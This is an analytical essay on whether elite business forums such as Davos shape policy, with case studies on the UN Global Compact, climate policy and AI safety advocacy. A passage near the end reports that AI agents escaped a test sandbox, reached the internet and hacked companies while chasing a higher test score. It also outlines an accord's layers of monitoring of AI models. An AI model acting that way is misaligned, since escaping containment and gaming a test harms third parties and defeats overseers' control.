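By the late 1990s opponents of globalization were well organized, and in 1998 they helped defeat an investment treaty that rich countries were negotiating. The UN's secretary-general, Kofi Annan, responded at Davos in January 1999 by asking executives to join a "global compact" that would give "a human face to the global market". The World Economic Forum says that he and Schwab had discussed beforehand how to win participants' support.

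Annan proposed that companies respect human rights, labour standards and the environment in their own operations. In return, the UN would help defend open markets against people who wanted to write such standards into trade agreements and punish countries that broke them. Huge protests at the WTO's meeting in Seattle ten months later made his warning look well timed. The UN launched the compact in 2000 with nine principles and added a tenth, on corruption, in 2004.

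Thousands of companies have joined the compact and must report on their progress every year. Its office can expel those that don't, but it doesn't inspect factories or punish abuses. The compact comes close to step four on the scale of uptake, since it has a permanent UN office funded by voluntary contributions from governments and companies. Its route is also well documented. Annan had an organisation that could carry out the proposal, and the WEF gave him the audience he needed.

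The compact is also a good example of absorption. In 2003, a group of UN human rights experts approved much stricter draft rules for multinational companies, including outside monitoring. International employers' organisations opposed the rules, and in 2004 governments declared that the draft had no legal standing, which left the voluntary compact in place. Its defenders can reasonably answer that the realistic alternative was no agreement, but the protesters had been asking for binding rules.

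### Why influence rose and then faded

Ballor and Pitteloud studied when forums of this kind had influence and why they lost it. They followed the careers of Davignon and of Paul Jolles, a Swiss trade diplomat who became chairman of Nestlé in 1984, and read private papers and the files of the Swiss and British business federations. Their study covers 1945 to the present. But such archives usually stay closed for 30 years, so the archival evidence ends in the mid-1990s, and the account of later years relies on public sources.

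For about 25 years after the Second World War, even the largest companies worked mainly through national federations. These were slow because they had to consult all their members, but they could claim to speak for a country's whole economy, and governments formally sought their views. The crises of the 1970s split them between exporters, which wanted open markets, and firms losing to foreign competitors, which wanted protection or subsidies. Meanwhile, developing countries and several international organisations were considering rules for multinationals.

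Some chief executives responded by forming smaller groups of like-minded people, in which it was easier to agree. These groups had their best years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when many governments were turning towards free markets and welcomed the help. Ballor and Pitteloud concluded that their success depended on those circumstances and that elected politicians could end it by losing interest. They give three main reasons for the decline:

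- **Duplication:** The forums multiplied and competed for the same guests and fees. As early as 1973 the British federation was "not very enthusiastic" about the Trilateral Commission, because so many other gatherings did the same thing. Jolles received so many invitations that he asked for a list explaining what each body was for.
- **Billionaire executives:** Someone as rich as Elon Musk can buy a social network or advise a president directly, and has little need to agree on a common position with other companies first. Such influence is unstable, as Musk's quarrel with Donald Trump showed.
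- **Backlash:** The forums became a symbol of undemocratic rule. By going around the federations, their members also stopped bargaining with the businesses that globalization had hurt, some of which later supported protectionism.

The account of the forums' rise is better supported than that of their decline. The best evidence of duplication dates from 1973 to 1989, before and during their most successful years, so duplication can't fully explain the later decline. The forums also still exist, and companies still pay a great deal to attend.

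Ballor and Pitteloud warn against a common mistake in research on elites, which is to treat connections as evidence of agreement. Sociologists have mapped who sits on which boards and belongs to which forums, and some have concluded from the dense connections that a united class runs the world economy. The archives show that business leaders who met regularly often agreed on very little. Shared membership proves only that two people could have talked. The forums' own reports are also poor evidence, because their staff have jobs to protect and future guests to impress. The same caution applies to the AI executives on Bilderberg's participant lists.

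They don't entirely follow their own advice not to treat ties as proof of influence. To show that the forums lost influence, they cite a network study by Bastiaan van Apeldoorn and colleagues. It found that foreign policy officials under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama had many ties to forums such as Bilderberg and the Trilateral Commission, while officials in Trump's first administration had few or none. But a lack of ties doesn't prove that the forums lost influence. Trump's tariffs are better evidence, because the forums had argued against such policies for decades.

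### A fragmented world and a new chair

The WEF no longer describes the open world economy as secure. Its 2026 Global Risks Report has a section titled "Multipolarity without multilateralism". The WEF surveyed its own network, which has more reason than most to hope for a revival of the earlier rules-based order, but only 6 percent of respondents expected one over the next ten years. Sixty-eight percent expected a multipolar or fragmented order in which powerful countries contest and enforce regional rules.

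President Trump, for example, threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland a few days before he arrived at Davos that same month. He withdrew the threat there after talking to NATO's secretary general. Although this major trade decision was announced at Davos, Trump alone had made the threat and chosen to drop it.

The WEF also lost its chair and its president. Schwab resigned as chair in April 2025, as an anonymous letter accused him and his wife of financial and ethical misconduct, which they denied. In August the WEF said its investigation had found no evidence of material wrongdoing by him. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé, served as interim chair until Fink and Hoffmann took over in August. Børge Brende, the WEF's president and a former Norwegian foreign minister, resigned in February 2026 after a review of his contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey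 Epstein. The WEF said the review had raised no concerns beyond what was already public. Alois Zwinggi, a long-serving manager, became interim president.

These departures could weaken the WEF more than similar ones would weaken a ministry. Hiepel attributes its founding mainly to Schwab's personal commitment and suggests studying his network to understand how ideas spread through it. A successor can't simply inherit that network, but the trustees have at least chosen Lagarde, who has run two public institutions and knows many finance ministers herself.

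### Conditions for success

Three things seem to have mattered most: a specific text, a public official willing to sponsor it, and members who would gain from the result.

| Case | Specific text | Willing public sponsor | Gain for members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Market | "Europe 1990", with a timetable | European Commission | Lower costs, larger market | Law |
| Lausanne meeting | None known | United States and Japan, later on | Wider access to markets | Unproven influence |
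| Doha meetings | None from the WEF | Governments divided | Wider access to markets | Stalemate |
| Global Compact | Nine principles | UN secretary-general | Better reputation at little cost | Voluntary scheme |

A written text gives officials something to adopt and lets outsiders check later what they took from it. A closed club also needs a sponsor because, as Graz argued, it can't turn its conclusions into law by itself. Members who expect to profit will keep lobbying long after the meeting, as members of the Round Table did. Salinas managed without a text because, as president, he could start negotiations on his own authority.

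Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and the investment treaty that failed in 1998 shows that a proposal can meet all three conditions and still fail. OECD members began negotiating the treaty in 1995. It had a detailed draft and the sponsorship of the richest countries' governments, and it would have given multinationals strong legal protection for their investments abroad. In 1997 campaigners obtained the draft and put it on the internet, where anyone could read which powers governments would be giving up. France withdrew in October 1998, and the negotiations ended within weeks.

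## The record on climate change

Climate change became a policy issue by a very different route from the Single Market. A small network of scientists and UN officials brought it to governments in the second half of the 1980s, and by 2005 some governments had binding laws on it. The WEF published its first Global Risks Report in January 2006. Business forums then brought plenty of attention, as well as pledges and partnerships, to a process that others had started.

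### From Villach to Toronto

In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions sponsored the meeting. The scientists concluded that in the first half of the 21st century the world would warm by more than it had at any time in human history, and they wanted scientists and policymakers to start working on responses together.

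Little of the science presented at Villach was new. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the Villach findings with earlier assessments and found that estimates of future warming had barely changed since 1981. Two years before Villach, the US National Research Council had looked at much the same evidence and recommended more research.

Franz gives several reasons why the Villach group went further. Its members attended in a personal capacity, and the organisers asked them to set aside their countries' interests. They also knew of a recent finding that methane and other gases could together matter as much as carbon dioxide, which meant serious warming might come by about 2030 instead of late in the century. In March 1985 governments had adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer, so another environmental treaty seemed possible. Thomas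 Malone, who had urged caution before the US Congress in 1984, changed his mind at Villach and called for a climate convention.

A few well-placed people then took these conclusions to governments. Gordon Goodman, who ran the Beijer Institute in Stockholm, had taken part at Villach. Several colleagues credit him with drafting the climate pages of the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report to the UN, which paraphrase and cite the Villach text. This evidence of influence is much stronger than the evidence for the WEF's role in the Uruguay Round, because the same person worked on both texts and the wording matches.

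The three sponsors also set up a six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in 1986, as the scientists had recommended. One member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later said the group had "no money and no muscle". Goodman therefore got a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in autumn 1987, one at Villach and one at Bellagio in Italy. Private philanthropy paid for a crucial stage of this work, as it later did for AI safety research.

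Participants at Bellagio proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, based mainly on how fast tree species can migrate. They estimated that this could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66 percent. Like the AI thresholds that governments promised at Seoul, such a limit depends on a judgement about how much damage is tolerable, and scientists have no special authority to make that judgement.

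In June 1988 Canada hosted a much larger conference in Toronto. The 341 participants included 118 officials and policy advisers, 73 physical scientists, 50 people from industry and the energy sector, and 50 environmental activists. They called for a 20 percent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions from 1988 levels by 2005. Franz found that this figure was nothing like the Bellagio calculation. The conference's energy group thought greater efficiency could provide half the cut and cleaner energy the other half. Some participants remember the target as a campaigners' demand, while others remember it as a compromise with governments that wanted to do almost nothing.

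The target became famous anyway, partly by luck. A heatwave in the United States had put climate change in the headlines, and so many journalists came to Toronto that the organisers had to add press rooms. Even so, global emissions from fossil fuels were about a third higher in 2005 than in 1988.

### Why governments took control of the science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first met in November 1988, five months after the Toronto conference. Michael Oppenheimer, who helped organise the 1987 workshops, said that Bellagio led to Toronto and that Toronto helped lead to the IPCC. But *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) found that the WMO's executive council had asked for an intergovernmental assessment in June 1987, before either meeting. (*Origin and Design* (2022), a history of the panel's founding, gives the date as May.) Toronto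 may have increased interest in the IPCC, but it came too late to have caused that decision. The 1985 Villach meeting came early enough that it could have contributed.

In Agrawala's account of what happened in between, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just helped to negotiate the ozone convention and wanted to go straight to a climate treaty. He wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, but American agencies could not agree on a reply. The Department of Energy objected to relying on the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department supported the idea of a treaty. The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and that action would be expensive.

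An assessment run by governments gave the Department of Energy official experts, the White House more time, and supporters of a treaty a process that could lead to one. American officials also wanted to keep Tolba from controlling the climate talks as he had controlled the ozone talks. Pearce and Mahony (2023) similarly attribute the intergovernmental design to American agencies that wanted governments to oversee such consequential science.

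There was also a more principled reason. Bolin, who became the IPCC's first chair, told a sceptical colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, didn't trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers. The six-member advisory group could not solve that problem. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations that had appointed them.

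Government control had drawbacks. Experts write the IPCC's reports, but governments approve the summaries line by line, so critics can dismiss the summaries as political bargains. The United States chaired the first working group on responses to climate change and, according to research cited in *Origin and Design*, used the position to play down the urgency of further action. But Jean Ripert, who chaired the later treaty negotiations, thought the IPCC had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. The UN's panel on AI faces the same choice between independence and official backing.

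Governments adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for rich countries, in 1997. The protocol came into force in 2005, the year the EU began to cap emissions from power stations and factories. Climate change had therefore reached step five on the scale of uptake before the WEF ranked it for the first time. Scientists, UN officials and civil servants got the issue onto the agenda, according to Agrawala's and Franz's accounts.

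### Climate in the Global Risks Report

From 2007 to 2010, no environmental risk was among the top five in the WEF's rankings for either likelihood or impact. Falling asset prices came first in most of those lists. Storms, floods and climate change entered the top five in 2011. In January 2016, a month after governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the failure to limit climate change and adapt to it ranked first for impact. By 2020, environmental risks held all five top places for likelihood.

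The WEF has since changed its questions, but an environmental risk has led its ten-year ranking every year since 2022. edie's *Davos 2024* (2024) reported that the top four risks that year were all environmental. In the 2026 edition, environmental risks took the top three places and half of the top ten. However, the same risks fell a long way in the two-year ranking.

| Environmental risk | Two years, 2025 edition | Two years, 2026 edition | Ten years, 2026 edition |
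|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 2nd | 4th | 1st |
| Pollution | 6th | 9th | 10th |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 17th | 24th | 3rd |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 21st | 26th | 2nd |

The average severity score of every environmental risk also fell in the two-year outlook, so the rise of other risks wasn't the whole explanation. The World Economic Forum called this "an absolute shift away from concerns about the environment". The share of respondents who chose extreme weather as the most likely crisis of the coming year fell from 14 to 8 percent.

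Close to three-quarters of respondents still expected a turbulent or stormy decade for the environment, a gloomier outlook than they gave for any other category. Tariffs and wars seem to have led them to see this slower problem as less immediate. A change in who answered is a less likely explanation, because the share of business respondents has fallen since 2024, when the WEF found that they saw environmental risks as less imminent than policymakers and civil society did.

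### Promises to buy and promises to lend

To address climate change, the forums have mostly favoured voluntary pledges, disclosure and partnerships. Almost a third of the 50 or so initiatives that organisations launched or advanced at Davos in 2024 concerned climate, energy or nature, according to edie. Of the three approaches, disclosure has got furthest into law. In 2020 the WEF and the four largest accounting firms published a common set of measures for companies to report, including greenhouse gas emissions. Britain made climate reporting compulsory for its largest companies in 2022, but it followed a framework from a task force of the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, rather than the WEF's measures.

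The WEF's best-known climate partnership is the First Movers Coalition, which it launched with John Kerry, the American climate envoy, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021. A steelmaker won't build an expensive low-emission plant without customers, and customers can't buy steel that nobody makes yet. Members therefore promise to buy certain amounts of low-emission products by 2030, so that producers can show a bank that demand exists. The pledges cover steel, aluminium, cement and concrete, aviation, shipping, trucking and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Governments can join as partners, and the World Economic Forum's *Private Sector Sends Powerful Market Signal to Commercialize Zero-Carbon Tech* (2022) lists India, Japan and Sweden among the early ones.

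The coalition grew from 35 members to 96 by January 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *First Movers Coalition* (2024), but had only 101 when the Forum published its *First Movers Coalition Impact Brief* (2026). The Forum counted more than 130 purchase agreements and investments and over $19 billion of pledged demand by 2030, which it estimated could avoid 26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so even complete success would directly avoid less than 0.1% of that amount.

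That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the coalition exists to start markets and hopes that others will follow. Plant construction is a better test, and the outlook in steel is discouraging. *Critical year for green steel in 2026*, from SEI, which grew out of Goodman's institute, put planned capacity for primary green steel at less than 2 percent of current world steel production. Aviation fuel has done better, but largely because of legislation. Mission Possible Partnership's *MPP Global Project Tracker report June 2026* (2026) attributes investors' confidence in cleaner aviation fuel to binding mandates, a telling admission from a partnership that the WEF helped to found. This also supports the coalition's basic theory, because mandates create the predictable demand that members try to create through promises.

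The Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero tried something similar with finance. Mark Carney launched it in April 2021 as the UN's climate envoy. It was not a WEF project, but it relied on similar voluntary promises from similar companies. Members agreed to reach net zero emissions by 2050 and to do their share of halving global emissions by 2030. By late 2022 the alliance had more than 550 members, which owned or managed over $150 trillion.

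*Throwing Fuel on the Fire* (McCully 2023), written for Reclaim Finance and other campaign groups, examined 56 of the largest members of the banking group. Between joining and August 2022, these banks provided at least $269 billion to 102 companies that were expanding fossil fuel production or coal power. Of this, $168 billion was loans and $101 billion was underwriting, in which banks help a company sell new bonds or shares. A month after the group's launch, several of its founders took part in a $10 billion loan to Saudi Aramco, the company with the largest plans to expand oil and gas production.

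During Davos in January 2023, openDemocracy's *Davos elite won't tackle climate crisis and global inequalities* (2023) brought the finding to a wider audience, rounding the sum to 270 billion and describing it as money the banks had "invested". Banks continued to finance expansion after joining, but McCully did not compare their lending with their earlier lending or with that of banks outside the alliance, so the figure doesn't show whether joining made any difference. Some of the money may have paid for other parts of the companies' business, but the data left out loans that a bank made on its own, so the true total was probably higher.

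The alliance at first required all members to meet the criteria of a UN campaign called Race to Zero. In 2022 the campaign specified that its members must phase out support for new fossil fuel projects, unless those projects capture their emissions. Large American banks objected, and in October the alliance announced that members no longer had to join the campaign. The alliance's individual groups were still partners of the campaign, so the obligation formally remained. But McCully found that only one of 161 banks, insurers and investors, La Banque Postale in France, had a robust policy against financing oil and gas expansion.

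The banking group had nearly 150 members at its peak and began losing them after Donald Trump's election in November 2024, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 3 October 2025 the remaining banks voted to close the group, keeping only its guidance available. The equivalent group for asset managers had suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left (ESG Dive, 2025). BlackRock's chief executive now co-chairs the WEF.

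A company in the First Movers Coalition agrees to pay extra for some of its supplies, whereas a bank that took its net-zero promise seriously would have had to refuse profitable customers. This may be why the coalition is still running and the main group in the banks' partnership is gone, though the banks also faced a legal threat that buyers of green steel did not.

### The responsible consumer

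The forums' preference for voluntary action can also affect people who have never heard of these partnerships. Markus Giesler and Ela Veresiu, who study consumer behaviour, argued in 2014 that Davos turns social problems into duties for individual shoppers. They interviewed delegates in depth over eight years, according to Science Codex's *Does Davos really accomplish anything?*. The delegates saw themselves as an enlightened elite that protected the common good from populism.

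Giesler and Veresiu identified four steps, which the summary illustrates with inequality:

1. Delegates redefine the problem as one of individual consumption. Inequality then results from people's bad choices and not from unregulated markets.
2. They argue that people can learn to choose well only by taking a greater part in markets.
3. They encourage governments to help create new markets for this purpose.
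4. The question of how to share wealth between rich and poor gives way to the question of how responsibly the poor behave as consumers.

The "green consumer" was one of the four characters whose creation they traced. Applied to climate change, the routine would begin with the idea that emissions come from people's shopping and travel. Companies would then offer greener products, and governments would support labels and incentives for them. Families would end up feeling guilty about their flights, and the rules for power stations would not change.

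This describes one kind of framing well, and it fits some of the WEF's advice on AI. In 2026 the WEF proposed public awareness and education as a remedy for disinformation, which leaves much of the work to the people who receive false content. But interviews with delegates are better evidence of what they believe than of what governments did afterwards. The idea also didn't come only from Davos, since the oil company BP popularised the personal "carbon footprint" in its advertising in the 2000s. And the First Movers Coalition doesn't fit the pattern, because it gives the task to large companies that buy steel and cement.

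### The retreat of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties. WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) notes that they included the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC, which American officials had done much to design. Withdrawing from the convention requires a year's notice, and it is unclear whether a president can do it without the Senate's consent, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

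Trump arrived in Davos two weeks later. Mathiesen (2026) reported in *Davos' climate resignation* that cutting emissions had a far smaller part in the programme than in earlier years. Sessions were now about resilience to drought, fire, floods and rising seas. Mathiesen linked the change to the organisers' political difficulties, since any talk of limiting fossil fuels might provoke Trump.

Preparing for damage is necessary because some warming will continue whatever anyone does about emissions. Poorer countries have asked for more help with these preparations for years. But flood defences do nothing about the cause, and nearly any audience can be persuaded to support them because they threaten no industry. The change had also begun before Trump returned to office. At Davos in 2024, climate sessions drew smaller crowds than AI sessions, and a *Fortune* editor wrote that climate was "playing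 second fiddle".

The WEF published its Global Risks Report days before the 2026 meeting, with extreme weather first in the ten-year ranking. The programme nevertheless had less on preventing climate change, which suggests that the ranking did not determine what leaders discussed. The two-year ranking matches the programme better, but probably because both reflect the same political mood. AI's fifth place in the ten-year ranking is therefore weak evidence that leaders will spend time on it, let alone accept limits on it.

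### Business support for the Paris Agreement

The best defence of the forums is that they made climate policy respectable among executives. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in the 1990s, oil, coal and car companies campaigned against it through a group called the Global Climate Coalition. The American Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Before the Paris conference in 2015, by contrast, the WEF organised an open letter in which almost 80 chief executives called for an ambitious agreement.

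The letter passes the hoop test, since the executives signed it before governments reached a deal. It may well have reassured ministers who feared a fight with industry. But the most important preparation was diplomatic, including a joint announcement of climate targets by the United States and China in November 2014. The Paris Agreement also lets each government choose its own target and places no duty on companies, so executives gave up very little by supporting it. Many of them urged Trump to stay in the agreement in 2017, but he left.

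Some of this support has lasted. The We Mean Business Coalition's *Statement on US withdrawal from the UNFCCC and IPCC* defended both institutions, arguing that companies depend on common rules when they plan investments in several countries. The coalition is separate from the WEF, so the WEF's share of the credit is hard to estimate. The forums probably widened business support for the Paris Agreement, and this probably made the agreement a little easier to reach, but nothing suggests that governments would have failed without them.

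### Attention and emissions

A critic could point out that emissions rose while Davos attendees discussed them. Environmental risks climbed to the top of the Global Risks Report between 2010 and 2020. Over the same period, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 389 to 412 parts per million, and it had reached 427 by 2025, according to figures published by Net Zero Investor.

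However, the concentration of carbon dioxide is a poor measure of effort, because the gas builds up in the atmosphere and its level can keep rising even when emissions fall. Yearly emissions from fossil fuels are more informative. They grew by about 3 percent a year in the 2000s but by less than 1 percent a year in the decade to 2025. A defender of the forums could therefore claim that growth slowed as elite attention increased.

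Neither comparison can settle whether the attention had any effect. Solar panels became much cheaper, helped by German subsidies and Chinese factories. China's economy grew more slowly, and the pandemic briefly cut emissions in 2020. Floods and heatwaves may have pushed executives to rank climate higher and governments to pass laws at the same time, so the two would move together even if neither influenced the other. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the WEF had ignored climate change. A more useful test would compare purchases by members of the First Movers Coalition with those by similar companies that never joined, but the WEF's count of 130 deals has no such comparison group.

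## What this means for AI safety advocacy

AI safety advocacy means organised efforts to make governments and companies act against severe harm from advanced AI. Campaigners can use an inside strategy, persuading officials and executives in private, or an outside strategy, applying public pressure. Working through elite forums is an inside strategy. But in 2026 many campaigners' demand for independent testing of frontier models before release advanced quickly in Washington, and no private forum has a documented role in that.

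### Is an invitation worth having?

The most obvious reason for AI safety advocates to attend these forums is access. A researcher who would wait months to see one minister might meet three in a day at Davos. But access doesn't guarantee influence. Stuart Russell had the WEF's attention in 2015 and 2017, yet it was 2023 before any government set up a body to work on the problem he raised.

Forums are also fast, because nobody has to follow their recommendations. The WEF published the Presidio recommendations about two months after the meeting that produced them, whereas the EU's AI Act, which companies must obey, took three years to go from proposal to law.

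A forum can also make an idea respectable. People who would dismiss a warning about machines escaping control as science fiction if it came from a protester may take it seriously from a central banker. In 2023, however, scientists and company heads made the warning that AI could cause human extinction respectable without a meeting, by signing a one-sentence public statement.

Officials who negotiate across borders also need terms with agreed meanings. State forums have supplied some, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system. Private forums have a weaker record. The most technical phrase in the Seoul ministers' statement came from safety researchers.

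The main argument against working through forums is that they can adopt a concern without acting on it. The WEF called loss of control "the ultimate threat" but recommended nothing specific against it, so a campaigner who had helped get that phrase printed would have achieved very little. Yet a weak text can become useful later. The Bletchley declaration imposed no duties, but EU negotiators repeated its wording on control in the preamble to a binding law.

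Hosts also have their own interests. Companies that sell AI services have seats on the WEF's board, and governments that host summits often want AI companies to invest. Campaigners who depend on invitations may soften their demands to keep being invited. But commercial interests don't always decide the agenda. Britain wanted an AI industry in 2023 and still devoted its summit to severe risks.

Closed meetings can also discredit a cause. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) quotes the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna: "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." People will also distrust campaigners who seem close to those billionaires. Campaigners can limit the damage by publishing what they asked for, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety do after their private sessions.

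Finally, the WEF may be a poor use of advocates' resources. Scandals have weakened its leadership, and it has recently achieved little on trade and climate. But companies still pay to join, and Christine Lagarde could restore some of its standing with finance ministries.

This suggests accepting an invitation when it takes little effort, but not building a campaign around getting one. State forums deserve more effort because the people who sign their texts can instruct a ministry. Campaigners have to start months ahead, though, since officials settle most of the wording before a summit opens.

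### Inside and outside strategies

Campaigners disagree about how much to invest in persuading elites. Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that the AI safety community was already strong at working through insiders but had neglected public campaigning. Elmore wants an indefinite global pause on frontier AI, but sees public campaigning as a complement to quiet lobbying. Public demands for a halt may make it easier for ministers to accept compulsory testing as a compromise.

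In 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on alignment theory for two decades, announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. It now openly calls for a worldwide stop to frontier development, although most officials consider that unrealistic. Members of a smaller group, Stop AI, have even less faith in persuading elites. They have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and accepted arrest, hoping to win over the public.

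Andrea Miotti of Control AI is willing to lobby the powerful, though he objects to trusting companies. He addressed his 2023 proposals to governments before they met at Bletchley Park. He warned them that an escape clause in the companies' safety policies let a company set its policy aside if it thought a rival was creating too much risk. Control AI has since lobbied legislators one by one, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly supported its call for binding rules. Parliamentarians are also an elite, but they can pass laws, and anyone can see which of them support the call.

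In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) of Anthropic defends a different inside strategy, a "race to the top" that works through the industry. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of it. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei bases this on his own experience of hiring and gives no figures.

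Amodei evidently doesn't think the race to the top is enough, because the same essay proposes legislation. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Miotti made a similar case against voluntary commitments three years earlier. But Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, while Miotti wants a worldwide cap on the size of models.

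### From an employees' letter to draft laws

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

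The letter probably attracted such wide support because its signatories did not ask for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories turned to the government because of what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone gives its rivals the lead.

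On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, replied that the companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Anthropic later showed that this was possible by delaying training of its next model by six weeks without any law requiring it, but it could not make its competitors wait.

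On 29 September the heads or presidents of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use that term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
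3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord imposes no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

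Two months later Amodei outlined what a law should contain. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside audits and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block the training or release of a dangerous model.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses building small custom models cannot.

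Audit requirements burden small firms more, because an audit takes a larger share of their revenue. Legislators could address this by applying the rules only to the most capable models, since a company that can afford to train one can also afford an audit. But this would exempt smaller models, and safety advocates have long warned that people can download these and remove their safeguards.

Critics who want regulation make a more awkward version of the charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race might preserve its lead, so Amodei could be sincere and still propose rules that suit his company.

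One way to judge a company's proposals is to check whether they would hurt the company. Letting the government block Anthropic's models could hurt Anthropic. But in October the company published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step it had broadly opposed. The draft also defined an AI catastrophe as an event that caused at least 50 deaths. Curi reported that a senior Anthropic official withdrew parts of the draft after complaints. Anthropic says it accepts an override only alongside strict federal rules. The episode is a good reason to let companies propose laws in public but have others draft them.

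### Do company heads set the agenda now?

Company heads no longer need Davos to bring a subject to governments' attention. Amodei can publish an essay on his own website and get responses from his rivals and the president's advisers within days. Trump can invite the same executives to a meeting in Washington. The resulting accord is no more binding than a WEF report, but Trump could turn parts of it into orders.

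They have much less control over what governments do next. In June, Trump signed an executive order under which companies could submit new models for review before release. It ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). OpenAI called for compulsory testing, The Decoder reported, and Amodei made a similar appeal, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But the September accord was voluntary, and Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing.

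The executives may be poor messengers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Curi found lawmakers in both parties tired of hearing about both prosperity and doom from the same people.

The dates help show how much credit the executives deserve. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on 14 September that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models. That was only two days after Amodei's essay, too soon for the essay to have inspired the idea. But he had asked for the same power in June, so his earlier proposal could have influenced the senators, though the timing doesn't prove that it did. The hacking incidents explain the senators'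 interest at least as well. The accord also reflects those incidents, since its signatories agreed to ensure that their models don't break into computer systems.

### What the public wants

A majority of Americans see AI as bad for society, according to a poll that Curi cited in October 2026. Lawmakers and regulators in Washington said the public backlash was already powerful.

Such unease dates back to at least 2023. Miotti cited polls from that year in which 82 percent of respondents preferred to slow AI down and 82 percent did not trust technology executives to regulate it. Those figures came from campaign groups, including his own, so the wording of the questions may have raised them. Three years later there was still no federal law to slow AI down, presumably because few people voted on the issue.

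Politicians now think public anger about AI can win them votes. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy told Curi that his party should campaign on the industry's political money and on data centres, and should "protect workers and kids", but he didn't list loss of control. Public anger therefore won't automatically help advocates who worry about extinction, and they may have to campaign alongside people who have other complaints.

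### Five conditions for independent testing

Earlier cases suggest five conditions for turning a demand into policy. The Single Market had the first three, which were a precise demand, a public sponsor in the European Commission, and companies that stood to gain. Climate science met the fourth when it acquired a permanent body, the IPCC. The fifth is outside pressure, which campaigners showed could influence policy when they put a draft investment treaty online in 1998. These cases are too few to support a forecast, but the conditions make a useful checklist for advocates.

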